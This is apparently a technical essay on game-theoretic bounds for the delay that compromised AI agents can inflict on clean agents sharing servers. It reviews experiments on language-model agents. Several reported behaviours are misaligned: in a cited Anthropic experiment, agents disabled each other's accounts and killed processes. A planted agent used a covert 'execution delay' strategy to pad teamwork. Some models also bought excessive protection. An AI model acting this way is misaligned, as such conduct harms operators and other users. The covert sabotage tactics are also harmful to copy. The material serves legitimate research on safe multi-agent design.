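Roth (2008), in *The Price of Malice in Linear Congestion Games*, addresses this combination. The clean players have no regret, and the analysis assumes nothing about the malicious players. The argument that settled Gairing's conjecture in the second section also gives a bound for this combination, and the derivation here uses that argument instead of Roth's.

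Suppose b agents are compromised. They may do anything, and may change their behaviour every round, but each adds at most one unit of load to any resource. Assume each resource's delay equals its load. In a given round, let a resource have N clean users and a total load of L, which is at most N + b. The clean agents' total delay in that round is the sum of NL over all resources. Let y be the number of clean agents that would use the resource in the best arrangement for the clean agents alone. If the clean agents' average regret is ε, their total delay, averaged over the rounds, is at most the average of the sum of y(L + 1) over all resources, plus ε for each clean agent.

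These are the two facts that the earlier argument combined, with b in place of Δ and one extra term for regret. The same inequality holds in every round, so

average clean delay ≤ (b + 2 + 1/(b + 2)) × optimum + (b + 3)/(b + 2) × ε.

With five compromised agents, the bound is 7.14 times the optimum plus 1.14 times the regret.

Here b is the number of agents that are actually compromised, not the expected number. In the pool of 100, b is at most nine about 97 percent of the time. When it is, the clean agents' average delay is at most 11.1 times the optimum, plus about 1.1 times their regret. This partly provides the stronger guarantee that an operator with commitments to meet would need. The optimum is now that of the clean agents alone, a slightly different baseline from the fully clean pool.

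Regret enters the earlier bounds at the same step. In a game played once, regret is the amount a clean agent could expect to save by switching. Gairing's published bound of 9 rises by 1.2 times the regret, and the sharper bound of 2.02 for 100 agents on ten shared servers rises by about 1.54 times the regret.

| Average regret, as a share of the optimal delay | Bound with five compromised agents in any pool with affine delay | Bound for 100 agents on ten shared servers |
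|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.14 | 2.02 |
| 10 percent | 7.26 | 2.18 |
| 50 percent | 7.71 | 2.79 |
| 100 percent | 8.29 | 3.56 |

In the general bound, regret matters little next to the malicious load. The clean agents' regret would double the bound only if it exceeded six times the optimal delay. On shared servers, where compromised agents can do less damage, poor choices by clean agents make up more of the total.

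Learning takes time, and many agents may not have enough of it. With K servers and delays that vary over a range R, the standard guarantee for a well-tuned weighted majority algorithm is a regret of at most

R × √(ln K / (2T))

after T rounds. With ten servers and delays between 0 and 100, that is 10.7 after 100 rounds, more than the optimal delay of 10. After 10,000 rounds it is 1.07. An agent that calls a model every ten seconds would need about 28 hours for that many calls, and most tasks end sooner. The formula describes the worst case, so real agents may learn much faster. But it also assumes that the agent sees the delay on every server after each round. An agent that sees only its own delay needs longer.

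Steep delay functions slow convergence further. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved that in routing with continuous traffic, no-regret play approaches an equilibrium at a rate that depends on the players' regret and on the maximum slope of any delay function. Delay rises very steeply near capacity.

### Nine agents and eight places

Experiments can show whether language-model agents come close to either condition. The best evidence on recent models comes from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), which uses data collected in October 2026. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. In every round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. A completes six jobs a round when it works, and B completes two. A was down at first and then recovered, but the status report was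 two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable.

To isolate the last decision, the researchers scripted the earlier rounds so that nine agents remained. They showed all nine the same record of a job that A had just completed. The agents could not communicate, and each had instructions to complete its own job.

With nine jobs and eight places, a perfectly coordinated group would complete eight jobs. If the agents knew both capacities and the number of remaining agents, each would choose A with probability 0.81 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. The table shows what 24 groups of each model did, first with only the success record and then with the record plus a different random number for each agent.

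| Model | Requests to A, out of 216 | Jobs completed per group | Jobs completed with a private random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 215 | 6.04 | about 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 6.00 | about 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

Without the number, no model reached the equilibrium figure. When all nine agents choose A, each has a six in nine chance of success, but an agent that switched to B would be certain to succeed, so each agent's regret is a third of a job. Gemini's agents made the opposite mistake and crowded onto B, the smaller server, where each had about a one in three chance of success while A had spare places.

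These figures count completed jobs, while the bound limits delay, but they can be roughly converted if each server's delay is its load divided by its capacity. Nine agents on A then wait 1.5 each. The best split, seven on A and two on B, gives an average wait of 1.13. An agent that switched alone to B would wait 0.5, so the regret is 1, or 89 percent of the optimum. With no compromised agents, the bound would allow a delay of 3.8 times the optimum, but the actual delay is 1.33 times the optimum, so even agents with high regret can be far from the worst case.

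Sol and Opus both ran with medium reasoning effort, but the extra reasoning did not solve the problem. Telling the agents how many competitors they had did not solve it either. Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna moved towards B with one layout of the status report and towards A with the other.

The private number helped because a mixed equilibrium requires agents to differ, and copies of a model that read the same text tend to give the same answer. The agents got no instructions on how to use the number. In a separate test, Sol treated it as a threshold. It never chose B when the number was below 0.7, and chose B in 44 of 66 decisions when it was higher. With the private number, Sol and Gemini came close to the equilibrium's 7.29 jobs. The other three models gained nothing, and Opus refused to answer in 72 of 216 cases, so an operator can't assume that a method that works for one model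 will work for another.

Crowding does no harm if there is enough room or time. Groups that all chose A lost nothing when only six jobs were left, or when there was a second round before the deadline. The same behaviour would do more damage in a pool where compromised agents had already used up the spare room or time.

### Agents that stop exploring

An agent cannot have low regret if it never tries the server that would have been best. In another test, Ezaki and colleagues scripted two rounds in which every agent used B, then let the agents choose freely in the remaining twelve. A had just recovered, but the report still showed it as down. With only the basic instructions, or with a reminder of the rules, Luna and Haiku did not choose A once in 1,152 decisions. When the agents were given a 69-word description explaining that A might recover, and a report with a separate time for each server's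 data, Haiku's agents chose A in 99 percent of decisions and Luna's in 58 percent. With the same description but a more compact report, both models almost never tried A.

No-regret algorithms keep trying every option now and then, but these agents did not. A compromised agent might exploit this by briefly flooding a server and then leaving. Clean agents that had marked the server as bad could keep avoiding it, so the harm could outlast the attack. Nobody appears to have tested this.

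Agents can also react too strongly to what they learn. In a version without any failure, Luna's agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A in the first round, and A turned ten of them away. Those ten all chose B in the second round, where each had a one in five chance of being served while A stood idle. The eight still waiting then all went back to A. Without the request counts, the rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the groups finished sooner.

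Ezaki and colleagues also report that, in an earlier experiment on route choice, warning agents about other drivers did not relieve congestion. All the agents received the same warning and reacted in the same way. In the mathematics, a clean agent compares its options at the loads the others actually produce, but language-model agents often have to guess those loads, and similar guesses lead them to the same choice.

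### Older models and a fixed capacity

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied repeated competition for a resource with a fixed capacity. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents decided independently whether to request one unit. They knew the number of agents, the capacity and the demand in recent rounds. An agent scored a point if it made a request and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

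With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8 percent. Agents that chose by flipping a fair coin would overload it in 31.25 percent. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can coordinate worse, but note that the two sets of runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities described in the prompts. All six models are now more than a year old.

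Coin flips are a sensible standard for safety, but they are not an equilibrium of this game. The scoring rule implies a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which each agent makes a request with probability of about 0.65 and overloads occur in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models were close to that figure.

The game also has two kinds of pure equilibrium: one in which exactly two agents make requests and there is never an overload, and one in which exactly three do and there always is. In the second kind, none of the three can gain by holding back alone, because demand would fall to two and the agent that held back would still lose a point. Any overload rate from 0 to 100 percent is therefore compatible with some equilibrium or a sequence of them, so the rate measures how badly the system performed but not whether the agents had settled.

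Regret is more informative here. In runs with three agents, a capacity of one and prompts that described every agent as an optimist, overloads occurred in 89 percent of rounds, and each agent made requests in nearly 90 percent. Under the scoring rule, at most one agent can score in any round, and none can if all three make requests. These figures imply that each agent scored in at most about one round in ten. If an agent had always held back while the others behaved as they did, it would have scored in more than 70 percent of rounds. These agents were far from no-regret play, even though they received feedback after every round.

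Three agents with cautious prompts overloaded the same resource in only 25 percent of rounds. The prompt made a larger difference than model size, so a company that changes its agents' instructions may also change how they share its servers.

The scoring rule limits how far this result applies to agent pools. It rewards an agent for staying away from an overloaded resource, but a real agent must call a model to finish its task. Clean agents in a pool therefore have a stronger reason to make requests than these agents had.

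*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used a similar game with seven agents and much smaller models (versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters). The agents were not given the number of agents or the capacity. With a capacity of one, the most elaborate version, in which agents learned and formed groups, produced overloads in 91.5 percent of rounds. If each agent had made requests independently with a probability of one in seven, about 26 percent of rounds would have been overloaded. When capacity exceeded about 60 percent of the number of agents, the elaborate versions performed best, with almost no overloads.

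The models in this experiment only predicted the next number in a sequence of past demand. Outside code turned the prediction into a choice and handled the learning and the formation of groups. The coin-flip baseline also had an advantage, because its probability was set to the ratio of capacity to agents, which the other agents did not know. The results are therefore better evidence about the rules in the code than about how a current language model would use a shared server. The finding that scarcity changes which design works best may still apply more generally.

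### Bidding for network capacity

Agents can reach an equilibrium if they have the right information. Yao and colleagues had Gemini Pro agents play a game in which each bids for part of a network's capacity and receives a share in proportion to its bid. When the prompt gave the payoff formula and told each agent to maximise its profit in the current round only, repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. When the prompt did not say whether to plan for one round or many, behaviour was unstable and depended heavily on the model.

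A third prompt included an explanation that all agents would profit if they lowered their bids together. Two agents given this prompt moved from the equilibrium towards the best joint outcome. At the equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. An agent that then raised its bid alone to about 0.35 would earn about 1.21, so each has a regret of about 0.31 even though both earn more than at the equilibrium. Regret raises the upper limit on harm, but agents with regret don't always do badly.

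Such cooperation may not survive a compromised agent. When Yao's group made one agent deviate from the cooperative level, the other almost immediately stopped giving weight to the first one's profit. With more agents, cooperation also failed if each could see only the total of the bids, not who made them. Agents in a shared pool usually see even less. A guarantee should therefore not rely on cooperation, although losing it does not by itself make the agents any worse than the self-interested ones the bound already assumes.

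Agents may also find ways to compete that a congestion game leaves out. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, list excessive demand for shared resources as a separate risk, and the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment showed this behaviour. In one of the paper's simulations, agents compete for a limited supply of cheap GPU time and can pay a fee to secure their place in the queue. Two agents can end up moving each other forward and delaying the rest without any explicit agreement, and warnings in the instructions often fail to prevent this. Even if each agent is responding sensibly to the queue's rules, the bound would not apply, because its delay functions depend only on how many agents use a resource, not on which agents they are.

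### Measuring regret in a running pool

If the servers record their load in every round, an operator can measure an agent's regret directly instead of inferring it from laboratory games. The operator compares the agent's average delay with what it would have been on each server, using the other agents' recorded load plus one unit for the agent itself. The largest saving is the agent's regret. With bundles of several resources, the same calculation applies to each bundle the agent could have used.

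The bound uses the average regret of the clean agents, but the operator may not know which agents are clean. The operator can safely substitute an upper limit on that average by adding up the regret of all agents, counting negative values as zero, and dividing by the smallest number of clean agents they consider plausible. If the total for the 100 agents is 180 seconds and at least 90 of them are clean, the clean agents' average regret is at most 2 seconds. A compromised agent can inflate this figure by choosing badly on purpose, which weakens the guarantee, but the guarantee still holds.

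## What clean agents know, and when malice lowers their cost

A clean agent that has not yet measured the servers has to choose based on what it believes about the other agents. Theorists have variously assumed that clean agents don't know malicious ones exist, that they know how many there are and expect the worst case, or, as in Gairing's model, that they know only the probability that each agent is malicious. The assumption can determine whether malice raises or lowers the clean agents' cost.

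### Ignorance and fear in the virus game

Moscibroda and colleagues studied the first two assumptions in their anti-virus game, where protection costs 1 and an infection costs L. The computers sit on a grid. A virus starts at a random computer and, if that computer is unprotected, spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones. With n computers, an owner whose computer is in an unprotected cluster of size k has an expected infection cost of Lk/n, so protection is worthwhile when k is greater than n/L.

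In a small example calculated here, 990 computers are arranged in ten columns of 99, with L = 10, so the critical cluster size is 99. If every second column is protected, each unprotected column is a cluster of exactly 99. Protected and unprotected computers then both bear a cost of 1, and none gains by switching. The average cost is 1, but a planner could reduce it to 0.47 by protecting every fourth row instead. The paper proves that such losses grow with the network, with the Price of Anarchy proportional to the cube root of n/L.

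Suppose three computers, one in each of three protected columns, are malicious and only pretend to have protection. They join four unprotected columns into one cluster of 399 computers, where each owner expects to lose about 4. If the other owners suspect nothing, their average cost rises from 1 to 2.2. In general, the Price of Malice follows the formula in the first section until the number of malicious players reaches about L/2, and beyond that it is proportional to L. Malicious players can also keep unaware players from ever settling by repeatedly announcing that they have dropped their protection and then taken it up again. Two malicious players can do this on any network, and on some networks one is enough.

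Under the second assumption, the owners know that three computers are malicious but not which ones, and each owner prepares for the placement that would be worst for itself. An owner in an unprotected column now fears a cluster of 399 and buys protection. One equilibrium keeps the protected columns and adds three protected computers to each of the other columns, cutting each into four segments of 24. Even if the three malicious computers joined four segments, the cluster would have only 4 × 24 + 3 = 99 members. The average cost with three malicious computers present is about 0.71, compared with 1 when everyone was honest, because the protection that owners buy out of fear also shields their neighbours.

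Moscibroda and his co-authors call this effect the fear factor and define it as the inverse of the Price of Malice. They prove that it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27. This upper bound doesn't guarantee any benefit, and in the small network the worst case hardly improves. In another equilibrium of the same fearful owners, only the third and eighth columns contain unprotected computers, 96 in each, and the average cost is 0.997. Every other owner stays protected because three fake neighbours could connect an unprotected computer there to one of those clusters and make a cluster of 100. Since the Price of Malice compares worst equilibria, the fear factor of this network is at most 1.003, although owners who happened to reach a better equilibrium would have an average cost almost 30 percent lower.

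According to the paper, the fear factor should shrink if players know more, such as how malicious players are statistically distributed. Gairing assumes that clean agents know this distribution. They minimise their expected delay and have no special fear of the worst case, yet malice can still lower their cost.

### Malicious load that diverts traffic

Babaioff and colleagues named this effect the windfall of malice. In their network, one unit of traffic can take either of two outer routes, each with one link that slows down with load and one link with a fixed delay of 1. A shortcut lets traffic use both variable links and skip the fixed ones. Its two branches also slow down with load.

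Without malice, all traffic takes the shortcut, half on each branch, and the delay is 1.5. A malicious player does the most harm by sending its share ε through both variable links and both branches. This slows the shortcut, so some clean traffic moves to the outer routes, which use one variable link instead of two. In the simplest version, the delay is half the load on a variable link and equal to the load on a branch. The total load on each variable link, including malicious traffic, falls from 1 to 1 − ε/3, and the clean delay falls to 1.5 − ε/6. At a malicious share of 5 percent, the clean delay is about 0.6 percent lower.

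If delays grow with the d-th power of load, the price of malice, measured as a rate, is −d/9. This rate becomes more negative without limit as d grows, but malice can never cut the delay by more than a third, because clean traffic on an outer route always has a delay of 1 on the fixed link.

The windfall is related to Braess's paradox, in which slowing down or removing a link can make everyone faster. An operator who found such a network would do better to remove the shortcut. In the simplest version, removing it cuts the delay by 17 percent, to 1.25, without any malicious traffic.

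### A tie that any risk breaks

The gain is much larger in the three-player game from the first section, where every agent uses its neighbours' resources in the worst equilibrium, at a cost of 5. Gairing modifies the game so that each agent is malicious with probability p, and a malicious agent loads all six resources. By his Theorem 6, the cost of the worst equilibrium then falls to 2 + 4p. When p is 5 percent, the cost is 2.2, less than half of what it was when every agent was certain to be clean.

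The reason is that malicious load falls on every resource, and the bad choice uses three resources while the good one uses two. If the other two agents stay on their neighbours' resources, a clean agent faces these expected delays:

| | No malice | Probability p of malice |
|---|---|---|
| It stays on its neighbours' resources | 5 | 5 + 4p |
| It returns to its own | 5 | 5 + p |

Any positive p breaks the tie. Gairing shows that returning saves a clean agent at least 3p whatever the other clean agents do, so the good state is the only equilibrium. The windfall factor approaches 5/2 as p shrinks. No game with affine delay can exceed that limit, because the windfall cannot exceed the Price of Anarchy.

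An operator should not count on malice lowering the cost of clean agents. At a risk of 5 percent, an agent that moves saves 0.15 out of 5.2, or about 3 percent. Agents that ignore such small differences will stay where they are, and malice then raises their cost from 5 to 5.2. Agents that are unaware of the malice and never measure their delay will also stay, because they still believe the options are tied.

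The operator can also break the tie on purpose by charging each agent the equivalent of 0.01 of delay for every resource it uses. An agent's delay plus charge is then 5.03 if it keeps the bad choice and 5.02 if it returns to its own resources. All agents then return, and their delay is 2 instead of 2.2. The windfall is a sign that the pool had a bad equilibrium that a small incentive could have removed.

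### Can AI agents tell who is compromised?

Language-model agents have to infer p from what their peers write and do, and the evidence on how well they can do this is mixed.

Anthropic tested whether an agent notices a lying source without being warned. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher lying rates, the routing accuracy of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better. Anthropic concludes that all the models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but don't tend to act on this unless prompted.

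Models do better when the task is explicitly to judge their peers. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models had to pick the most reliable of four peers from a record of earlier interactions. Most models were right more than 90 percent of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, the strongest models scored above 85 percent, while two small ones scored between 40 and 52.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

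Agents can also mistake clean agents for malicious ones. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the task of rewriting the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. All three were clean, since each was carrying out its instructions, but they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to disable each other's accounts and kill each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended by force or did not end.

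Warning agents about malicious peers can make cooperation worse even when there are none. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents try to agree on a number. With no malicious agents present, groups of the small model Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement in 75.4 percent of runs. When the prompt mentioned that malicious agents might be present, that fell to 59.1 percent, and reaching agreement took twice as long. This is the opposite of the fear factor, which Wattenhofer and two other researchers proposed. The task was to agree, not to share resources, and the model is far from the current frontier, so the result does not rule out a fear factor among stronger agents. But an operator cannot expect one from simply adding a warning to the prompt.

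The attack that matters most for delay, prolonging the work with needless detail and checks, is also among the hardest to spot. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Who's the Mole?*, where they placed one malicious agent in each team and gave it one of four covert strategies. On one set of questions, in teams without a leader, this strategy, called execution delay, raised token use by 68 percent while accuracy fell only from 85 to 83 percent. The researchers then built a detector that looks for changes in an agent's apparent personality and questions suspects.

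| Strategy of the malicious agent | Detector's F1 score, by team structure |
|---|---|
| Arguing for a plausible but inferior answer | 78 to 81 |
| Shifting the group to a different question | 72 to 74 |
| Presenting false information as settled | 71 to 73 |
| Execution delay | 65 to 70 |

The F1 score combines the share of malicious agents that the detector finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. A perfect score is 100. For execution delay in teams without a leader, the detector found 56 percent of the malicious agents, and 76 percent of its accusations were correct. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, so current agents may be better at both hiding and detecting malice.

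Accusations would be less reliable in the pool of 100, where only five agents are compromised on average. If the detector finds 56 percent of them and wrongly flags, say, 5 percent of the clean agents, it will flag about three compromised agents and five clean ones. Removing all eight would still lower Δ from 5 to about 2.2 and the second section's exact bound from 7.1 to 4.4, but the pool would lose five useful workers.

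To use the bound, though, an agent only needs to know how many agents are compromised, not which ones. In some pools, it can estimate that number from the delay. On the ten shared servers, a compromised agent that loads all ten adds about 0.9 to everyone's delay. A clean agent that expected a delay of 10 and measures 14.5 can infer that there are about five such agents, if it can rule out a surge in honest demand. This estimate may soon be out of date, because the share of compromised agents can change while a system is running, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out.

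### From a correct estimate to a good decision

Some models respond badly even to good information about a peer. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios. In each scenario, the model decided three times in succession whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. All the rules and costs were known, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9 percent of the scenarios. The other six did so in 56.5 to 81.5 percent.

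Most of these models noticed the evidence but bought too much protection. In one scenario, the cheapest policy was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. In 32 scenarios where one kind of check was not worth its price, Gemini bought it 26 times and Sonnet 29 times. Chu and Huang also supplied the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, which removed some errors and introduced others. Telling agents the true value of p may therefore not be enough to make them act as Gairing's clean agents do.

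### The bound under a wrong estimate

The first inequality in Gairing's proof is that, given its beliefs, no clean agent could lower its expected delay by switching. If the agents' estimate of p is wrong, the inequality holds only for the delays they expect, not for their actual delays. The following results, derived here, show how much such an error can matter. They assume that delay equals load, that all agents have the same risk, and that clean agents expect compromised ones to load every resource.

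Suppose first that clean agents are unaware of malice. If N of them plan to use a resource, they expect a delay of N, but the true expected delay can be as high as N + Δ, which is at most 1 + Δ times what they expected. Their choices are an equilibrium of the game without malice, where the Price of Anarchy is 2.5, so their delay is at most 2.5(1 + Δ) times the optimum, or 15 times for Δ = 5.

A closer look lowers this to 12. Let y again be the number of users a resource has at the optimum. By the equilibrium condition, the sum of y(N + 1) − N² over all resources is not negative, so adding 1 + Δ times that sum to the clean agents' total delay cannot make it smaller. For whole numbers N and y, and Δ of at least 1,

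N² + ΔN + (1 + Δ)(y(N + 1) − N²) ≤ 2(1 + Δ)y².

The delay of unaware agents is therefore at most 2(1 + Δ) times the optimum.

A simple pool reaches this limit as it grows. Each of 100 agents can use either its own server or both the next agent's server and a spare one that no other clean agent needs. If all of them choose the second option, unaware of any malice, each expects a delay of 2 and has no reason to switch, because it would also expect 2 on its own server. With a 5 percent risk that each agent floods every server, the true delay is 2 × 5.95 = 11.9, while the optimum is 1, so Gairing's published bound of 9 does not hold here. Agents who knew the risk would expect a delay of only 6.9 on their own servers and would switch to them. Once all had switched, the delay would be 5.95.

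Overestimating the risk can do just as much harm. Suppose that each of 100 agents has its own server and that they also share one large server, whose delay is 0.059 times its load. If everyone uses the shared server, the delay is 5.9. An agent that believes each of the others has a 5 percent chance of being compromised expects a delay of 5.95 on its own server, so it stays on the shared one. If no agent is actually compromised, each could have had a delay of 1 on its own server. The mistaken belief therefore does about as much harm as five compromised agents do in the pool with one server per agent.

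When agents overestimate Δ, they expect a delay at least as long as the true one, so the exact bound holds with their estimate in place of Δ. When their estimate is too low but not zero, the bound for that estimate must be multiplied by (1 + Δ)/(1 + the estimate). The table applies these rules to a pool where the true Δ is 5.

| Number of compromised agents that clean agents expect | Upper limit on delay, relative to the optimum |
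|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 22.0 |

The guarantee is still usable when the estimate is half or twice the true number. Large overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates, because the limit keeps growing with the estimate, while complete ignorance less than doubles it. Several current models readily overprotect themselves, so an operator has reason to give agents a realistic number instead of a general warning.

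Agents that share a pool for a long time don't need an estimate, because the no-regret bound from the previous section holds whatever agents believe. An agent that keeps measuring all its servers can stop using a slow one without knowing whether a hijacked agent or many honest agents slowed it down.

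## Compromise that strikes many agents at once or spreads

Even an accurate estimate of Δ gives an agent only an average. Gairing's model treats compromises as independent and fixes their probabilities before play begins. But one event can compromise many agents that run on the same model or read the same files, and one compromised agent can compromise others. A common cause changes the distribution around the average while leaving the average almost the same, whereas spread from agent to agent raises the average itself.

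### Four groups of twenty-five

Suppose the company's 100 agents fall into four groups of 25, and the agents in a group share a model, a prompt and a set of tools. An attack that works on one works on all 25. Each group has a 5 percent chance of being compromised as a whole, independently of the other three. Each agent's risk is still 5 percent and Δ is still 5. (This example and the figures drawn from it are calculated here and do not come from a published source.)

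If agents are compromised independently, the chance that 20 or more are compromised at once is about one in ten million. The chance rises to 18.5 percent if the agents are in four groups whose members are all compromised together, because one compromised group is enough to reach 20.

Yet the clean agents' average delay falls. If an agent is clean, the other 24 in its group are clean too, so any compromised agents must be among the remaining 75. Their expected number is 5 percent of 75, or 3.75, compared with 4.95 when the risks are separate. In the pool where each agent has its own server and a compromised agent loads all of them, the expected delay drops from 5.95 to 4.75. On the ten shared servers, it drops from 14.5 to about 13.4 if each serves a similar mix of groups.

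There is a general rule behind this. If M agents are compromised, there are M(n − M) pairs of one clean and one compromised agent. The average number of such pairs, divided by the average number of clean agents, gives the number of compromised agents that a typical clean agent faces:

Δ − V/(n − Δ),

where V is the variance of M. The more the number of compromised agents fluctuates, the fewer of them a clean agent meets on average. The table shows the result for groups of different sizes, all with Δ = 5. The last column refers to the pool with one server per agent.

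| Groups | Chance that any agent is compromised | Chance of 20 or more | Compromised agents a clean agent expects | Its expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups of 1 | 99.4 percent | 0.00001 percent | 4.95 | 5.95 |
| 20 groups of 5 | 64 percent | 1.6 percent | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| 4 groups of 25 | 18.5 percent | 18.5 percent | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| 1 group of 100 | 5 percent | 5 percent | 0 | 1 |

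The last row makes no sense as a measure of safety. The company loses its entire pool one time in twenty, yet malice causes no delay, because when all 100 agents are compromised together, no clean agent ever shares a server with a compromised one. The social cost leaves out compromised agents for a good reason, but this means the Price of Malice cannot reflect a failure that compromises every agent.

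The four-group pool is harder to deal with because it still has clean agents that can be harmed. Most of the time, no group is compromised. When one is, each clean agent with its own server waits 26 times as long as it should, and the delay on the ten shared servers more than triples, to 32.5. The difference matters to an operator who has promised customers a maximum delay. With separate risks, the bound for agents with little regret stayed at or below about 11.1 times the optimum with 97 percent probability. With four groups, the operator must allow for 25 compromised agents to have the same confidence, which raises the bound to 27 times the optimum.

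If delay is convex in load, the average gets worse too. If delay equals the square of the load, for example, the clean agents' expected delay in the one-server pool would rise from about 40 with separate risks to about 112 with four groups.

### Where the proof uses independence

The first step of Gairing's proof relies on agents being compromised independently. A clean agent calculates its expected delay from the others' overall probabilities of being malicious, and so expects a malicious load of at most Δ on any resource. If the others are more likely to be compromised when this agent is not, the load it expects can exceed Δ.

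The number of compromised agents that a clean agent expects can't be much higher than Δ. Δ is an average over the times when the agent is clean and the times when it is compromised. In the most extreme case, other agents are compromised only when this agent is clean, which is a share 1 − p of the time, so a clean agent expects at most Δ/(1 − p) compromised agents. With Δ = 5 and p = 0.05, that is 5.26.

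The rest of the proof needs a small repair, derived here for equal risks and delay equal to load. Gairing works with average loads, and correlation makes products of averages unreliable. The remedy is to argue about each draw of types separately and take the average at the end. In a given draw, let a resource have N clean users, let b be the number of compromised agents in the pool, and let z be the number of clean agents whose optimal bundle contains the resource. By the equilibrium condition, the clean agents' total delay is on average at most the average of

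sum of z(N + b + 1).

As before, the product zN is at most cN² + z²/(4c), and the sum of N² is at most the clean agents' delay in that draw. If y agents use the resource at the optimum, z averages (1 − p)y and the product zb averages at most yΔ. Gairing's remaining steps then give the published formula with Δ/(1 − p) in place of Δ. In the running example, the bound rises from 9 to about 9.3 for any pattern of correlation.

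So the average guarantee hardly needs independence. Roughgarden explains why with a general theorem, which he traces to earlier work on auctions. A bound of this kind still holds when types are correlated if the move each player compares its own choice with depends only on that player's type. In Gairing's game, the comparison is with the best arrangement of a fully clean pool, which doesn't depend on anyone's type.

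### Games in which correlation does real damage

Many games lack that property. In *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*, Syrgkanis (2012) proved that guarantees for games with full information carry over to games with independent private types, including congestion games whose players have private weights. The paper left open the case where types are not independent.

Roughgarden's routing example shows how much delay can increase when agents' types are correlated. In a version with servers, there are 100 agents and 110 servers, and each server's delay equals its load. Ten randomly chosen servers are open to every agent, and each agent is also randomly assigned one private server that nobody else may use. An agent sees its eleven permitted servers but can't tell which one is private. If agents could tell, each would use its private server and wait 1. Because they can't, choosing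 at random among the eleven is an equilibrium, with an expected delay of about 9.2. The ratio between these two delays grows like √n with the number of agents n, whereas with independent types it could never exceed 5/2.

No agent in this example is malicious. The damage occurs because the agents' private tasks overlap in a way no single agent can see. Something similar would happen in a company if a single event, such as an outage, sent 100 investigating agents to the same few tools even though each had an uncrowded alternative it could not recognise.

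Selfishness is not the main cause of the loss either. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) studies a broad family of resource-sharing games and measures each equilibrium by the fraction of the best possible value it achieves. The worst equilibrium achieves at least half when players' types are independent, but with correlated types the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of players. With correlated types, even fully cooperative players can suffer a loss of the same order if each must act on its own type alone. Sharing information might recover that loss, which better incentives could not.

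Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2020) report in *Price of Anarchy of Simple Auctions with Interdependent Values* that correlated private values in auctions of several items can make the Price of Anarchy grow as a power of the number of bidders. This is another reason for caution about markets where AI agents with similar models, and therefore similar valuations, bid against each other.

For continuous traffic, however, Correa, Hoeksma and Schröder show in *Network congestion games are robust to variable demand* that the known bounds on the Price of Anarchy still hold when chance determines which streams of traffic travel, with any correlation between them. A pool of very many small agents may therefore be safer in this respect than a pool of a few large ones.

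It also matters whether clean agents work at the same times. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, let each player take part independently with some probability. If no player takes part more than a quarter of the time, the Price of Anarchy is at most 4/3, and it reaches 5/2 only as participation becomes certain. If a scheduler started all the agents on the hour, every active agent would meet every other, and the worst case would again be 5/2, even for agents that are idle most of the day. Cominetti and colleagues handle common causes, such as the weather, by analysing the game separately for each state of the cause. An operator can treat compromise the same way, computing one bound for when all groups are clean and another for when one is compromised.

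### Agents that choose alike

Anthropic's experiments suggest that the groups in a real pool can be large. Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance" because they tend to do the same thing when the model, the surrounding software and the context are the same, even where they could do almost anything. The shared branch name and the flooded job queue are two cases. In another, a swarm of agents who could talk to each other throughout each had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

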